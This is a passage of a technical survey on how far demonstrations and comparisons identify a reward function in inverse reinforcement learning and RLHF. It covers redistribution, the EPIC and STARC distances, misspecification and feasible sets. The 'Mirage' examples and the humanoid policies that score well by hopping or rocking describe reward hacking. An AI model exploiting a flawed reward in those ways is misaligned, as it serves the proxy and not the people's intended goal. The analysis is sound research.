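Comparisons from a judge who never makes mistakes can be insufficient for choosing an action when the results of actions depend on chance. For example, three outcomes might have values of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward, and 0, 2 and 3 under another. An agent can either take the middle outcome for certain or gamble, with equal chances of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is the better option under the first reward and the worse option under the second. The judge ranks the three outcomes the same way under both rewards, so the agent can't determine from the ranking which option to choose.

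A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers the middle outcome to the worst one 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more. With enough repeated comparisons, the learner can infer the difference in value from these frequencies.

If a judge who never errs compared gambles over trajectories instead of single trajectories, the answers could provide nearly as much information as noisy comparisons. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing gambles determines the returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, which is a classical result of utility theory applied to trajectories. Noisy comparisons also determine the scale, which matters in RLHF because the reward is weighed against a KL penalty.

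This depends on the exact form of the noise. Suppose the judge picks the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however large the gap. The frequencies then reveal only the order of the outcomes. A learner who applied the Bradley–Terry formula would infer a gap of about 2.2 for every pair: worst and middle, middle and best, and worst and best. That is impossible, because the first two gaps must add up to the third.

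The result for noisy comparisons of fragments fixes the reward for every possible transition, but it relies on comparing a single step with a fragment of no steps, which nobody asks people to do in practice. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so the probability of preferring the single step is σ(R), which gives R directly. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of the probabilities. The constant is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but if the agent can end them, a positive constant rewards it for continuing. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

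The environment determines how much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about rewards. Suppose there is one state with two actions, which earn 1 and 1.9, and γ is 0.9. Taking the second action once has the same return as taking the first action twice, since 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A judge who is indifferent between them reveals the exact ratio of the two rewards. But in an environment where only one transition earns anything, rewards of 1 and 100 for that transition produce the same rankings.

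### Rewards that depend on the next state

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B equally often. If the reward is 1 in both cases, the action earns 1 on average. If it is 11 for reaching A and −9 for reaching B, the average is still 1. The two rewards therefore give the same Q-values, and so the same policies computed from them. No demonstrations from this environment can distinguish the two rewards. Redistribution also covers any change to the reward for a transition that never happens, since this does not affect the average.

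This ambiguity is harmless in the training environment. But if the action leads to A 90 per cent of the time after deployment, the equal rewards still average 1, while 11 and −9 average 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 9 = 9. Another action that reliably earns 5 is then the better choice under the equal rewards but the worse choice under 11 and −9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Suppose we pick any target number for each state and action where the next-state probabilities differ between training and deployment. Some reward then fits the demonstrations perfectly and has exactly those targets as its averages after deployment. Optimizing a learned reward could therefore lead to almost any behavior in the new environment.

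The proof solves two equations for each state and action. With x as the reward for reaching A and y as the reward for reaching B, a target of −100 requires

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = −100

The solution is x = −125.25 and y = 127.25. Such a pair of equations always has a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

The theorem sets no limit on the size of the rewards, and small changes in the environment require very large ones. If the probability of reaching A rises only from 50 to 51 per cent, an average of 9 requires rewards of 401 and −399. A learner restricted to rewards between −10 and 10 could not get an average above 1.18. Restricting the reward class, as a neural network or its training might, can therefore give some protection against small errors in a simulator, although errors at each step may add up over a long trajectory.

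Comparisons avoid this ambiguity for transitions that occur. A judge who sees one trajectory reach A and another reach B has no preference if both earn 1, but will almost always choose A if A earns 11 and B earns −9. This assumes that the judge sees which state the agent reached.

Redistribution also disappears if the reward ignores the next state, because reward then can't be shifted between next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses, including that of Cao and colleagues, missed this part of the ambiguity because they considered only rewards that ignore the next state. Whether that restriction is justified depends on the task.

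Even then, a simpler problem remains, because rewards that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose an electrician rewires the thermostat so that "on" cools the room and "off" warms it. An agent that learned a reward for the switch position will keep choosing "on", while one that learned a reward for warmth will choose "off". Potential shaping leaves the optimal behavior unchanged in every environment when the shaping term uses the state that the agent actually reaches. But the formula of Cao and colleagues averages over next states in the old environment, and that average is wrong after the rewiring. This ambiguity is still smaller than the one from redistribution, since it has one free number for each state instead of one for each state and action.

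The transitions never change in plain text generation, so the transfer problem matters only when a model browses the web or runs code. In those cases, the results of its actions may differ between training and deployment.

### Learning from more than one environment

Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity that a change of environment exposes. Suppose that, with the original wiring, we also observe an impatient person who has the same reward but a discount factor of 0, so they care only about the current step. If they like the switch, they still turn the heater on 73 per cent of the time. If they like warmth, neither action affects the current step's reward, so they choose each one half the time. We can therefore tell from their choices whether the shared reward is for the switch or for warmth.

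Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two maximum-entropy agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in environments with different transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of that agent's unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state-action pair but only two unknowns for each state. If the equations differ enough from each other, they determine the reward up to an added constant.

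The original condition for this was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent equations it contains. For n states, the rank must be 2n − 1. When only the discount factor differs, the test is whether the actions have enough influence. There must be a state in which two actions lead to different average values, however we assign values to the states, unless all the values are equal. The thermostat passes because its two actions always lead to different states.

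Many real environments fail this test. Suppose the state also records whether it is raining outside. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days would not change how anyone uses the heater, because the heater has no influence on the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward when some part of the state evolves entirely on its own. In the response-level version of RLHF, the prompt is such a variable. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the variable.

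Rolland and colleagues show that a reward is easier to identify if it is restricted to a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Function approximation can therefore help with identification, as long as the true reward is such a sum.

The choice of environment also matters. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a learner who can observe behaviour in any environment it chooses. The number of environments it needs to learn a reward on d states to within an error of ε grows only with log(d/ε). *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that have the same features in different layouts. Feedback from one grid produces a reward that works in both. Even unlimited feedback from the other grid leaves more rewards possible, some of which fail in the first grid.

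With limited data, the environments must also differ enough. For the thermostat, a second person with a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0 would be sufficient in theory. But that person would switch on 73.1 per cent of the time if they liked the switch and 72.9 per cent if they liked warmth. Separating these figures by two standard errors would take more than 150,000 observed choices, compared with about 20 for a person with a discount factor of 0.

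### Deadlines

A deadline, like a second environment, can distinguish between rewards. Suppose the thermostat will stop after ten steps. Before the last step, a person who likes the switch and a person who likes warmth behave identically. At the last step, the first still switches on 73 per cent of the time, but the second has no future warmth to gain, so chooses at random.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a deadline is enough to identify the reward. They consider maximum-entropy behaviour with a known number of steps and deterministic transitions. With λ at 1, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return, so if one trajectory is 2.7 times as common as another from the same starting state, its return is about 1 higher. The data therefore fix all returns up to a constant for each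 starting state, which Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means the data also fix the reward for every state and action, up to a single constant.

A learner can work out individual rewards from returns only if trajectories visit the states in different proportions. In a maze where every move takes a mouse from the left side to the right or back, the mouse spends three of six steps on each side, whichever route it takes. Adding 1 to every reward on the left and subtracting 1 from every reward on the right would therefore leave the undiscounted return of every six-step route unchanged. If the mouse can also stay where it is, its routes differ in how long they spend on each side, and the learner can detect the change.

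Kim and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when every state and action is reachable from every other. If a reward is weakly identifiable, it can be strongly identifiable exactly when the lengths of the environment's loops have no common factor greater than 1, and it then is for any sufficiently distant deadline. A single state where the agent can stay put meets this condition, so they advise a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences to build a maze where the mouse can stand still.

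Random transitions can rule out even weak identifiability. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, a maximum-entropy agent has no reason to prefer any action. One state could be worth 10 more than the others without affecting the agent's behaviour. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions, but only when the actions give the agent enough control over where it goes.

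In text generation, the transitions are deterministic, but there are no loops. A partial response of ten tokens can occur only after exactly ten steps, and the model never returns to it. Cao and colleagues prove that identifying every individual reward requires a time at which all states are reachable, so no amount of this kind of data can show how a response's score divides among its tokens. This doesn't affect the objective, because the ranking of policies depends only on the total score.

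### The premises behind these results

These proofs all apply to finite environments where the learner fully observes the states and actions, but their other assumptions differ.

| Result | Needs unlimited data? | Model of the human | Needs a policy free to take any form? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rewards can produce the same data | No | The one stated for each kind of data | No | None |
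| Optimal demonstrations fix the optimal policy | Yes | Always optimal | Yes, if the agent is to use it | The person takes every tied action |
| Noisy data fix the ranking of policies | Yes | Boltzmann-rational, maximum-entropy or Bradley–Terry | No | Same environment |
| Transfer theorem | No | Any that depends only on Q-values | No | Rewards depend on the next state and can have any size |
| Two discount factors or environments fix the reward (Cao and colleagues) | Yes | Maximum-entropy | No | Known transitions and discount factors; rewards ignore the next state |
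| A deadline fixes the reward (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Maximum-entropy | No | Deterministic transitions with suitable loops; known deadline; rewards ignore the next state |

The negative results depend least on the environment being finite. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of maximum-entropy demonstrations to continuous states and actions, with a fixed number of steps. In this setting, the reward is still identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to its values in places the demonstrator has zero probability of visiting.

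The result about rankings covers every policy, including those a neural network can represent. But it requires the learner to find a reward that fits the data exactly in every state the policy might reach.

This requirement is hard to meet even for a table. The formula for maximum-entropy behaviour contains the logarithm of each action's probability, which is very sensitive to errors when the probability is small. If a person takes an action once in 1,000 times but it appears once in 500 times in a limited sample, the inferred reward is too high by 0.69λ. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies how errors in the estimated policy carry over to the reward as something that any statistical guarantee must control. If the sample never includes the action, its estimated probability is zero and the inferred reward is minus infinity. A learner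 then has to assume how that action resembles others, as a neural network does for every state and action.

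## Measuring how wrong a learned reward is

So far, we have treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. By this standard every neural reward model fails, because a network trained on a finite sample will never match the true reward exactly, even after we allow for shaping and scaling. A usable guarantee needs a distance between rewards, chosen so that optimising a learned reward close to the true one yields nearly as much true return as optimising the true reward itself.

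### Why comparing the numbers fails

The obvious way to measure the distance between two rewards is the Euclidean or L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the earlier choice among three actions, the true rewards were 3, 2 and 0. Rewards of 300, 200 and 0 are about 357 away from these but rank every policy the same way. The distance between rewards of 0.03, 0.02 and 0 and rewards of −0.03, −0.02 and 0 is only about 0.07, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

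Engineers usually avoid the problem by testing the learned reward in other ways. They can check it on held-out data, but a policy trained on the reward will reach situations those data don't cover. They can also train a policy and watch what it does, but this takes a lot of compute, and if the policy behaves badly, the fault may lie in the training rather than the reward. Good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is right either. In the earlier choice among three actions, a wrong reward did no harm until the best action became unavailable.

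### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that needs no policy training. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and uses the last term to centre the result. Shaping that raises a state's potential lowers the average reward for leaving that state by the same amount, so the first two averages cancel the change in potential.

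Suppose we shape the thermostat's reward with a potential of 10 in the warm state and 0 in the cold one, and draw states and actions with equal probability. The shaped reward looks very different from the original, but the first step turns both into the same table.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold to cold | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
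| Cold to warm | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Warm to warm | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Warm to cold | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

The shaped reward averages 5 for leaving the cold state, −5 for leaving the warm state, and 0 overall. The entry for cold to warm is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5.

The remaining steps remove scale and measure what is left. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

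D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that this distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for the rewards R_A and R_B, and let G_A be the expected return under R_A. Then

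G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ is the size of the reward (its root mean square) and K measures coverage. Neither policy may, at any time step, make a transition more than K times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. The theorem assumes finite states and actions, and a version for continuous spaces replaces K with a smoothness condition. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, so it also covers an unseen deployment environment, as long as coverage is adequate there.

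The constants in the bound are large. If the coverage distribution weights all eight entries of the thermostat's reward table equally, K is 8 and the bound is about 900 times the distance. The largest possible loss with this thermostat is 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.01.

In practice, a learned reward can be much further from the true reward and still lead to good behaviour. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models for a simulated maze in which a point has to move round a wall to a goal. They measured coverage in several ways, including with a random policy and a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

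| Reward | Distance from true reward (random) | Distance from true reward (mixture) | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
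| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, those a small distance from the true reward produced policies with good returns, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so with coverage from random behaviour, Mirage has a smaller distance than any of the learned rewards. With coverage from the expert alone, its distance is 0.00005. But a policy trained on Mirage goes to the remote spot and does about as badly as the worst policy in the table.

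### STARC

EPIC's first step removes shaping but not redistribution over next states, so transitions that never happen can dominate the distance. Suppose two thermostat rewards both assign 1,000 to the impossible event that switching on leads to a cold room. Otherwise, one gives 1 for ending in a warm room and the other gives 1 for ending in a cold one. They rank all policies in opposite orders. But if the coverage distribution gives all eight entries equal weight, the EPIC distance between them is about 0.001, because the entries of 1,000 are so much larger than the rest. The regret bound still holds, but only because those entries also make ‖R_A‖ about 500. The bound is therefore about 600, although the largest possible loss is 10.

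EPIC distance can also be too large. Two rewards that differ only by redistribution rank all policies identically, but their EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore changed the first step so that it removes shaping and redistribution together. STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances. The simplest version picks any fixed policy π, such as choosing at random, computes its value function V, and replaces the reward with

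E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

The average is over the next states that the action can lead to, so impossible transitions have no effect. The result is the advantage of each action under π. If coin tosses control a thermostat, the reward for warmth becomes 0.5 for switching on and −0.5 for switching off, and the reward for cold becomes the reverse.

The second step divides each adjusted reward by its size, and the third measures the distance between the results. With the L2 distance, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1, the two thermostat rewards are now 1 apart, as they should be. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

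The regret bound also becomes stronger. Suppose training on a learned reward R₂ moves an agent from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ with at least as high a return under R₂. The loss in true return is then at most

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max G₁ − min G₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where max G₁ and min G₁ are the best and worst true returns that any policy can get. The constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. There is a matching lower bound. For some other constant L, some pair of policies always loses at least L times the same quantity. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

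The proofs assume finite sets of states and actions, but they don't assume that training finds an optimal policy. The upper bound covers any two policies, so it still applies when a network can represent only some of them. The lower bound may not hold for the network, because the network may be unable to represent the pair of policies with the large loss. STARC ignores the scale of the reward, which matters in RLHF with a KL penalty, so neither bound covers that case.

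STARC's extra accuracy requires knowing the environment, or at least being able to sample from it. EPIC deliberately ignores the transition probabilities so that one measurement can cover many environments. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance that ignores transition probabilities can give a lower bound on regret, because in an environment where actions have no effect, even optimizing the opposite reward causes no loss.

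Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. They then estimated the distance from samples for a robot arm with continuous states and actions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, which is enough to choose between reward models. But a regret bound depends on the distance itself, and sampling noise alone would have given a perfect reward a large distance here.

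More generally, neural rewards make the first step of either method difficult. EPIC combines states and next states at random, so it evaluates a reward model on transitions unlike anything in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the model's outputs are inaccurate on such transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, of which an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. They also object that STARC needs a value function, which in a large environment means training another network and can take almost as much computation as training a policy.

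### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A distance between rewards also lets us measure how much a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) use STARC for this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Let f be the learner's model of how a reward leads to behaviour, and let g be how the person really behaves. The model f is ε-robust to g if every reward the learner could infer from the person's behaviour using f is within ε of the true one. They also add conditions to exclude degenerate cases, such as behaviour that f cannot explain at all.

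If a learner misjudges how consistent a Boltzmann-rational person is, or the weight λ on entropy in the maximum-entropy model, it gets only the scale of the reward wrong, which is harmless however large the error. Otherwise, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates an error exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person would under some reward at most ε from their own.

By contrast, a slightly wrong discount factor can lead a learner to a reward that makes an agent choose the wrong route. In the earlier two-route example, the short route pays 5 and the long one pays 0 and then 6. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values the long route at 5.4, and a learner can tell from their choices that they prefer it by 0.4. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, it might explain this preference with rewards of −91 and then 105.93 on the long route, which are also worth 5.4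 at 0.91. At the person's real discount factor of 0.9, those rewards are worth only 4.34, so an agent trained on them with that factor would take the short route.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where actions make a difference. The standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor. The person's behaviour is consistent with two rewards that are nearly opposite when judged by another discount factor, so the distance between them is nearly 1. Any reward the learner infers is therefore at least about 0.5 away from one of them. For comparison, two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

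The same theorem holds for errors about the environment, this time because of redistribution. Suppose a robot on a slippery grid tries to go right and ends up moving right, up-right or down-right equally often. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for right, −1 for down-right and 5 for up-right, so someone steering the robot would behave the same way under either reward. On a floor that isn't slippery, however, the robot would get 1 for going right under the first reward and −1 under the second. A learner that wrongly assumes the floor isn't slippery will infer the same reward in both cases, so the inferred reward must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

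Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter just as much. Someone who values a warm room at 0.01 switches the heater on 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who values it at −0.01 does so 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference, which puts the inferred reward at a distance of 1 from the true one.

### How far the worst case bears on practice

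These results are about the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards can violate the definition. In the thermostat example, the preference is so weak that getting it backwards lowers total return by at most 0.1. This is still a complete failure under STARC, which measures loss relative to the difference between the best and worst policies.

The discount example depends on implausibly large rewards. With an error of 0.01, the learner gets the route wrong only if it infers a second reward above 40, so a learner restricted to rewards between −10 and 10 would still choose correctly. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, provided that the true reward satisfies them. But limiting the size of rewards helps less when they are far in the future. A reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps is worth 3.7 now with a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.3 with 0.98. Published estimates of how people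 discount the future differ by much more than these two factors do.

How the agent uses the reward also matters. If the learner wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and also trains the agent with 0.91, the agent takes the long route, as the person would. In general, an agent trained this way prefers the same actions as a Boltzmann-rational person, because the inferred Q-values have to reproduce how often the person takes each action. The person's most frequent action in each state therefore has the highest inferred Q-value. The error causes problems when the agent uses a different discount factor or environment from the one the learner assumed, or when its network cannot represent the optimal policy.

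Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. The theorems about discount factors and environments matter less for models that only write text, where discounting is rare and the transitions are known, than for models that browse the web or run code.

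### What it would take for a language model

Removing shaping is easy for a language model if we treat each complete response as one action. The value of a prompt under the reference policy is then the average score of the responses that policy gives, so STARC's first step subtracts this average from the score of each response. This removes any offset that depends only on the prompt. If we use the same sampled responses for both rewards, the removal is exact, without the noise that spoiled the robot-arm estimate.

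The token-level version takes far more computation because every partial response has its own value. Estimating each value from 16 sampled completions would take 8,000 completions for a single 500-token response. These estimates are unnecessary for plain text, since only the total score affects the ranking of policies. For a model that uses tools, estimating the value of intermediate states may be unavoidable.

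Coverage is much harder to achieve. Almost all responses sampled uniformly would be gibberish, so the natural choice is to sample from the reference policy. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response. If that response has 100 tokens and the reference policy assigns each a probability of one half, K in the EPIC bound is at least 2^100, or about 10^30, which makes the bound useless.

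A text version of Mirage is easy to construct. Suppose the true scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is correct except that one response in 10,000 contains a trick that gives it a score of 10 when its true score is 0. Over samples from the reference policy, the distance between the two rewards is 0.05, which is less than the distance for the successful comparison-based reward in the maze. But with β = 1, the best policy for the reward model produces responses with the trick 57 per cent of the time. Its average true score is 0.43, compared with 1 for a policy trained on the true reward.

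The remaining obstacle is that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances for cases where the data include it. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a proxy trained on a very large set of human judgements. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, a reward model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε. But we would need another way to establish ε. They also suggest comparing reward models with each other, and they take agreement between different methods as a good sign. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share training data or a base model, since they may then share mistakes.

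Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the true reward themselves. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train small language models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. In a simplified test with 500 short sentences, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.40. In the larger experiments, the reward recovered from the 410-million-parameter model classified toxic text correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, slightly better than the training reward itself. A perfect copy of the training reward would therefore have been slightly less accurate, so accuracy on labels doesn't measure distance from the training reward.

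Harmless prompt-dependent offsets can also lower a rank correlation that pools different prompts. *IR³* (2026) recovers a reward by training a network to distinguish the RLHF-trained model's response from several baseline responses to the same prompt. Offsets cancel in that comparison, so the data cannot determine them. Evaluators of this method should therefore subtract each prompt's average reward before computing the correlation.

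Two papers from 2026 apply EPIC to rewards built with modern models, both in simulated control tasks. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that compute rewards from images and a description of the task. Fine-tuning brought those rewards closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) instead uses EPIC to study how reward functions change when language models revise them. The models write the functions as computer code, train simulated robots on them and revise the code. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this.

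The reference rewards supplied with the tasks would also be an unreliable standard for measuring distance. On two tasks, walking and crawling with a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and human raters judged that all 9 moved unnaturally. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. A learned reward at distance 0 from these references would have the same faults.

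## Learning from demonstrations when states are too many to list

Most results on demonstrations so far assume the learner knows how a person behaves in every state. When there are more states than anyone can visit, the learner must infer what the person would do in one state from what they did in others. Linear models are the simplest way to do this, and we can still prove theorems about them.

### The feasible set

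No amount of demonstration picks out a single reward, so much of the recent theory aims to find every reward that fits. The feasible set contains all the rewards under which the demonstrator, or "expert", is optimal. Let J_E(r) be the expert's expected return under a reward r, and let J*(r) be the highest return that any policy can get. Then r is in the feasible set if

J*(r) − J_E(r) = 0

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) argue that estimating the feasible set is useful because it postpones the choice between rewards, so an analysis can measure how much the demonstrations alone reveal. When there are few enough states to list in a table, existing algorithms can estimate this set from a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states.

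A linear MDP replaces the table with d features, which are numbers that describe a state and an action. The reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. The Q-values of every policy are then weighted sums of them too, so a learner needs only d weights for each time step, however many states there are. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent observes its reward, the amount of data needed therefore depends on d and not on the number of states.

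### One exception among a million states

The same structure does not help a learner estimate the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, even in a linear MDP, any reliable algorithm needs expert samples in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the learner can pick any state and ask what the expert would do there.

The proof uses a problem with one step, two actions and one feature, which is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The first action therefore earns θ in every state, and the second earns 0. If the expert always takes the first action, any θ of 0 or more fits. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, θ must be at most 0 to fit that state and at least 0 to fit the others, so only θ = 0 fits. With a million states, a learner that has checked half of them and seen only the first action still can't tell whether θ can be positive.

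This one-step problem has the same form as the response-level version of RLHF, with prompts as states. The bound is on the number of samples, not computing time, so a faster algorithm cannot get around it. A more flexible model doesn't help either, because a guarantee for any class of environments that includes all linear MDPs has to cover this example too. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) apply this argument to several standard classes. They also prove the same bound for imperfect experts when the learner knows only a range for how far the experts fall short of the optimum.

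Knowing more about the expert helps. If the learner already knows the expert's policy in every state, it only has to explore the environment, and how much it must explore depends on d, not on the number of states. The weaker assumption that the expert's actions have similar features in similar states can also be enough. The learner can then query the expert in one state per neighbourhood and infer the expert's actions in the others, provided that different actions have clearly different features. Assuming only that each action's features vary smoothly between states is not enough, because this doesn't restrict which action the expert chooses. A neural network that generalises from one prompt to another relies on some assumption of this kind about people, usually an unstated one.

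### When the features leave out the true reward

When the reward is stored in a table, some non-zero reward always fits an expert who takes one action in each state. When it is a weighted sum of features, the only reward that fits may be zero. For example, someone who wants a comfortable room switches the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm. Suppose we consider only one step, and the only feature is whether the heater goes on. Switching it on in the cold room is optimal only if the feature's weight is at least 0, and switching it off in the warm room is optimal only if the weight is at most 0. The weight must therefore be 0, which makes every policy optimal.

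More generally, in each state we can subtract the features of each action the expert rejected from the features of the action the expert chose. A non-zero set of weights fits only if all these differences lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. If no time step has such a hyperplane, only the zero reward fits.

Lazzati and colleagues instead state the condition as a hyperplane that separates all the expert's features from all the rejected ones, pooled across states. This is too strict. Suppose the expert's action has a feature of 1 and the alternative has 0.75 in one state, and the values are 0.5 and 0 in another. No threshold separates 1 and 0.5 from 0.75 and 0, but any positive weight makes the expert optimal in both states, which is all their proof needs.

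An engineer who sees a zero reward can at least tell that something is missing. If all the demonstrations come from winter, when the room is always cold, the engineer gets no such warning. Any positive weight fits, so the learner infers that the person likes having the heater on, and an agent trained on this reward will heat the room all summer. Restricting the reward to one feature removes nearly all the ambiguity, but it also excludes the true reward, and the engineer cannot discover this from the winter data.

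### Rewards compatibility

The lower bound depends on a yes-or-no test that treats a reward that almost fits the same as one that doesn't fit at all. In the example with a million equally likely states and θ = 1, an expert with one exception loses only a millionth of the best return. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the test with a score, the expert's shortfall J*(r) − J_E(r), where a lower score means a more compatible reward. They call this framework "rewards compatibility".

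They illustrate it with an expert who chooses a muffin (true reward 1) over a cake (0.99) and a soup (−1). The table also shows the true reward an agent would get by optimising each candidate.

| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score | True reward of the candidate's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly prefers cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
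| Prefers soup, dislikes muffin | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Slightly prefers soup | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | −1 |

The score correctly separates the second candidate from the third. But the last candidate also scores 0.01, and an agent trained on it would choose the soup, the worst option. Lazzati and colleagues accept this because the expert's choice of the muffin doesn't show how the cake compares with the soup. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the third candidate's rewards by 200 lowers its score from 2 to 0.01 without changing which option is best under it, and a reward of zero for every option gets a perfect score. An appendix to their 2024 paper offers a multiplicative version of the score.

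Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one candidate reward at a time and decides whether its score is below a threshold. It works in two phases.

1. It explores the environment without a reward, collecting enough data to plan well for any reward that may come later.
2. For each candidate, it estimates J_E(r) from the demonstrations and J*(r) by planning with the exploration data, and subtracts one from the other.

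In a linear MDP, the expert's return is a weighted sum of the average features along the demonstrations, so the algorithm needs to estimate only d averages per time step. A single unusual state barely affects these averages. In the one-feature example, about 10,000 random states are enough to estimate to within one percentage point how often the expert takes the first action, however many states there are.

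The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the true one. If CATY-IRL accepts estimated scores up to ε, it then accepts every reward in the feasible set and none with a true score above 2ε. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, with H steps per episode, a linear MDP requires

H³d · log(1/δ) / ε² demonstrations and H⁵d · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² episodes of exploration

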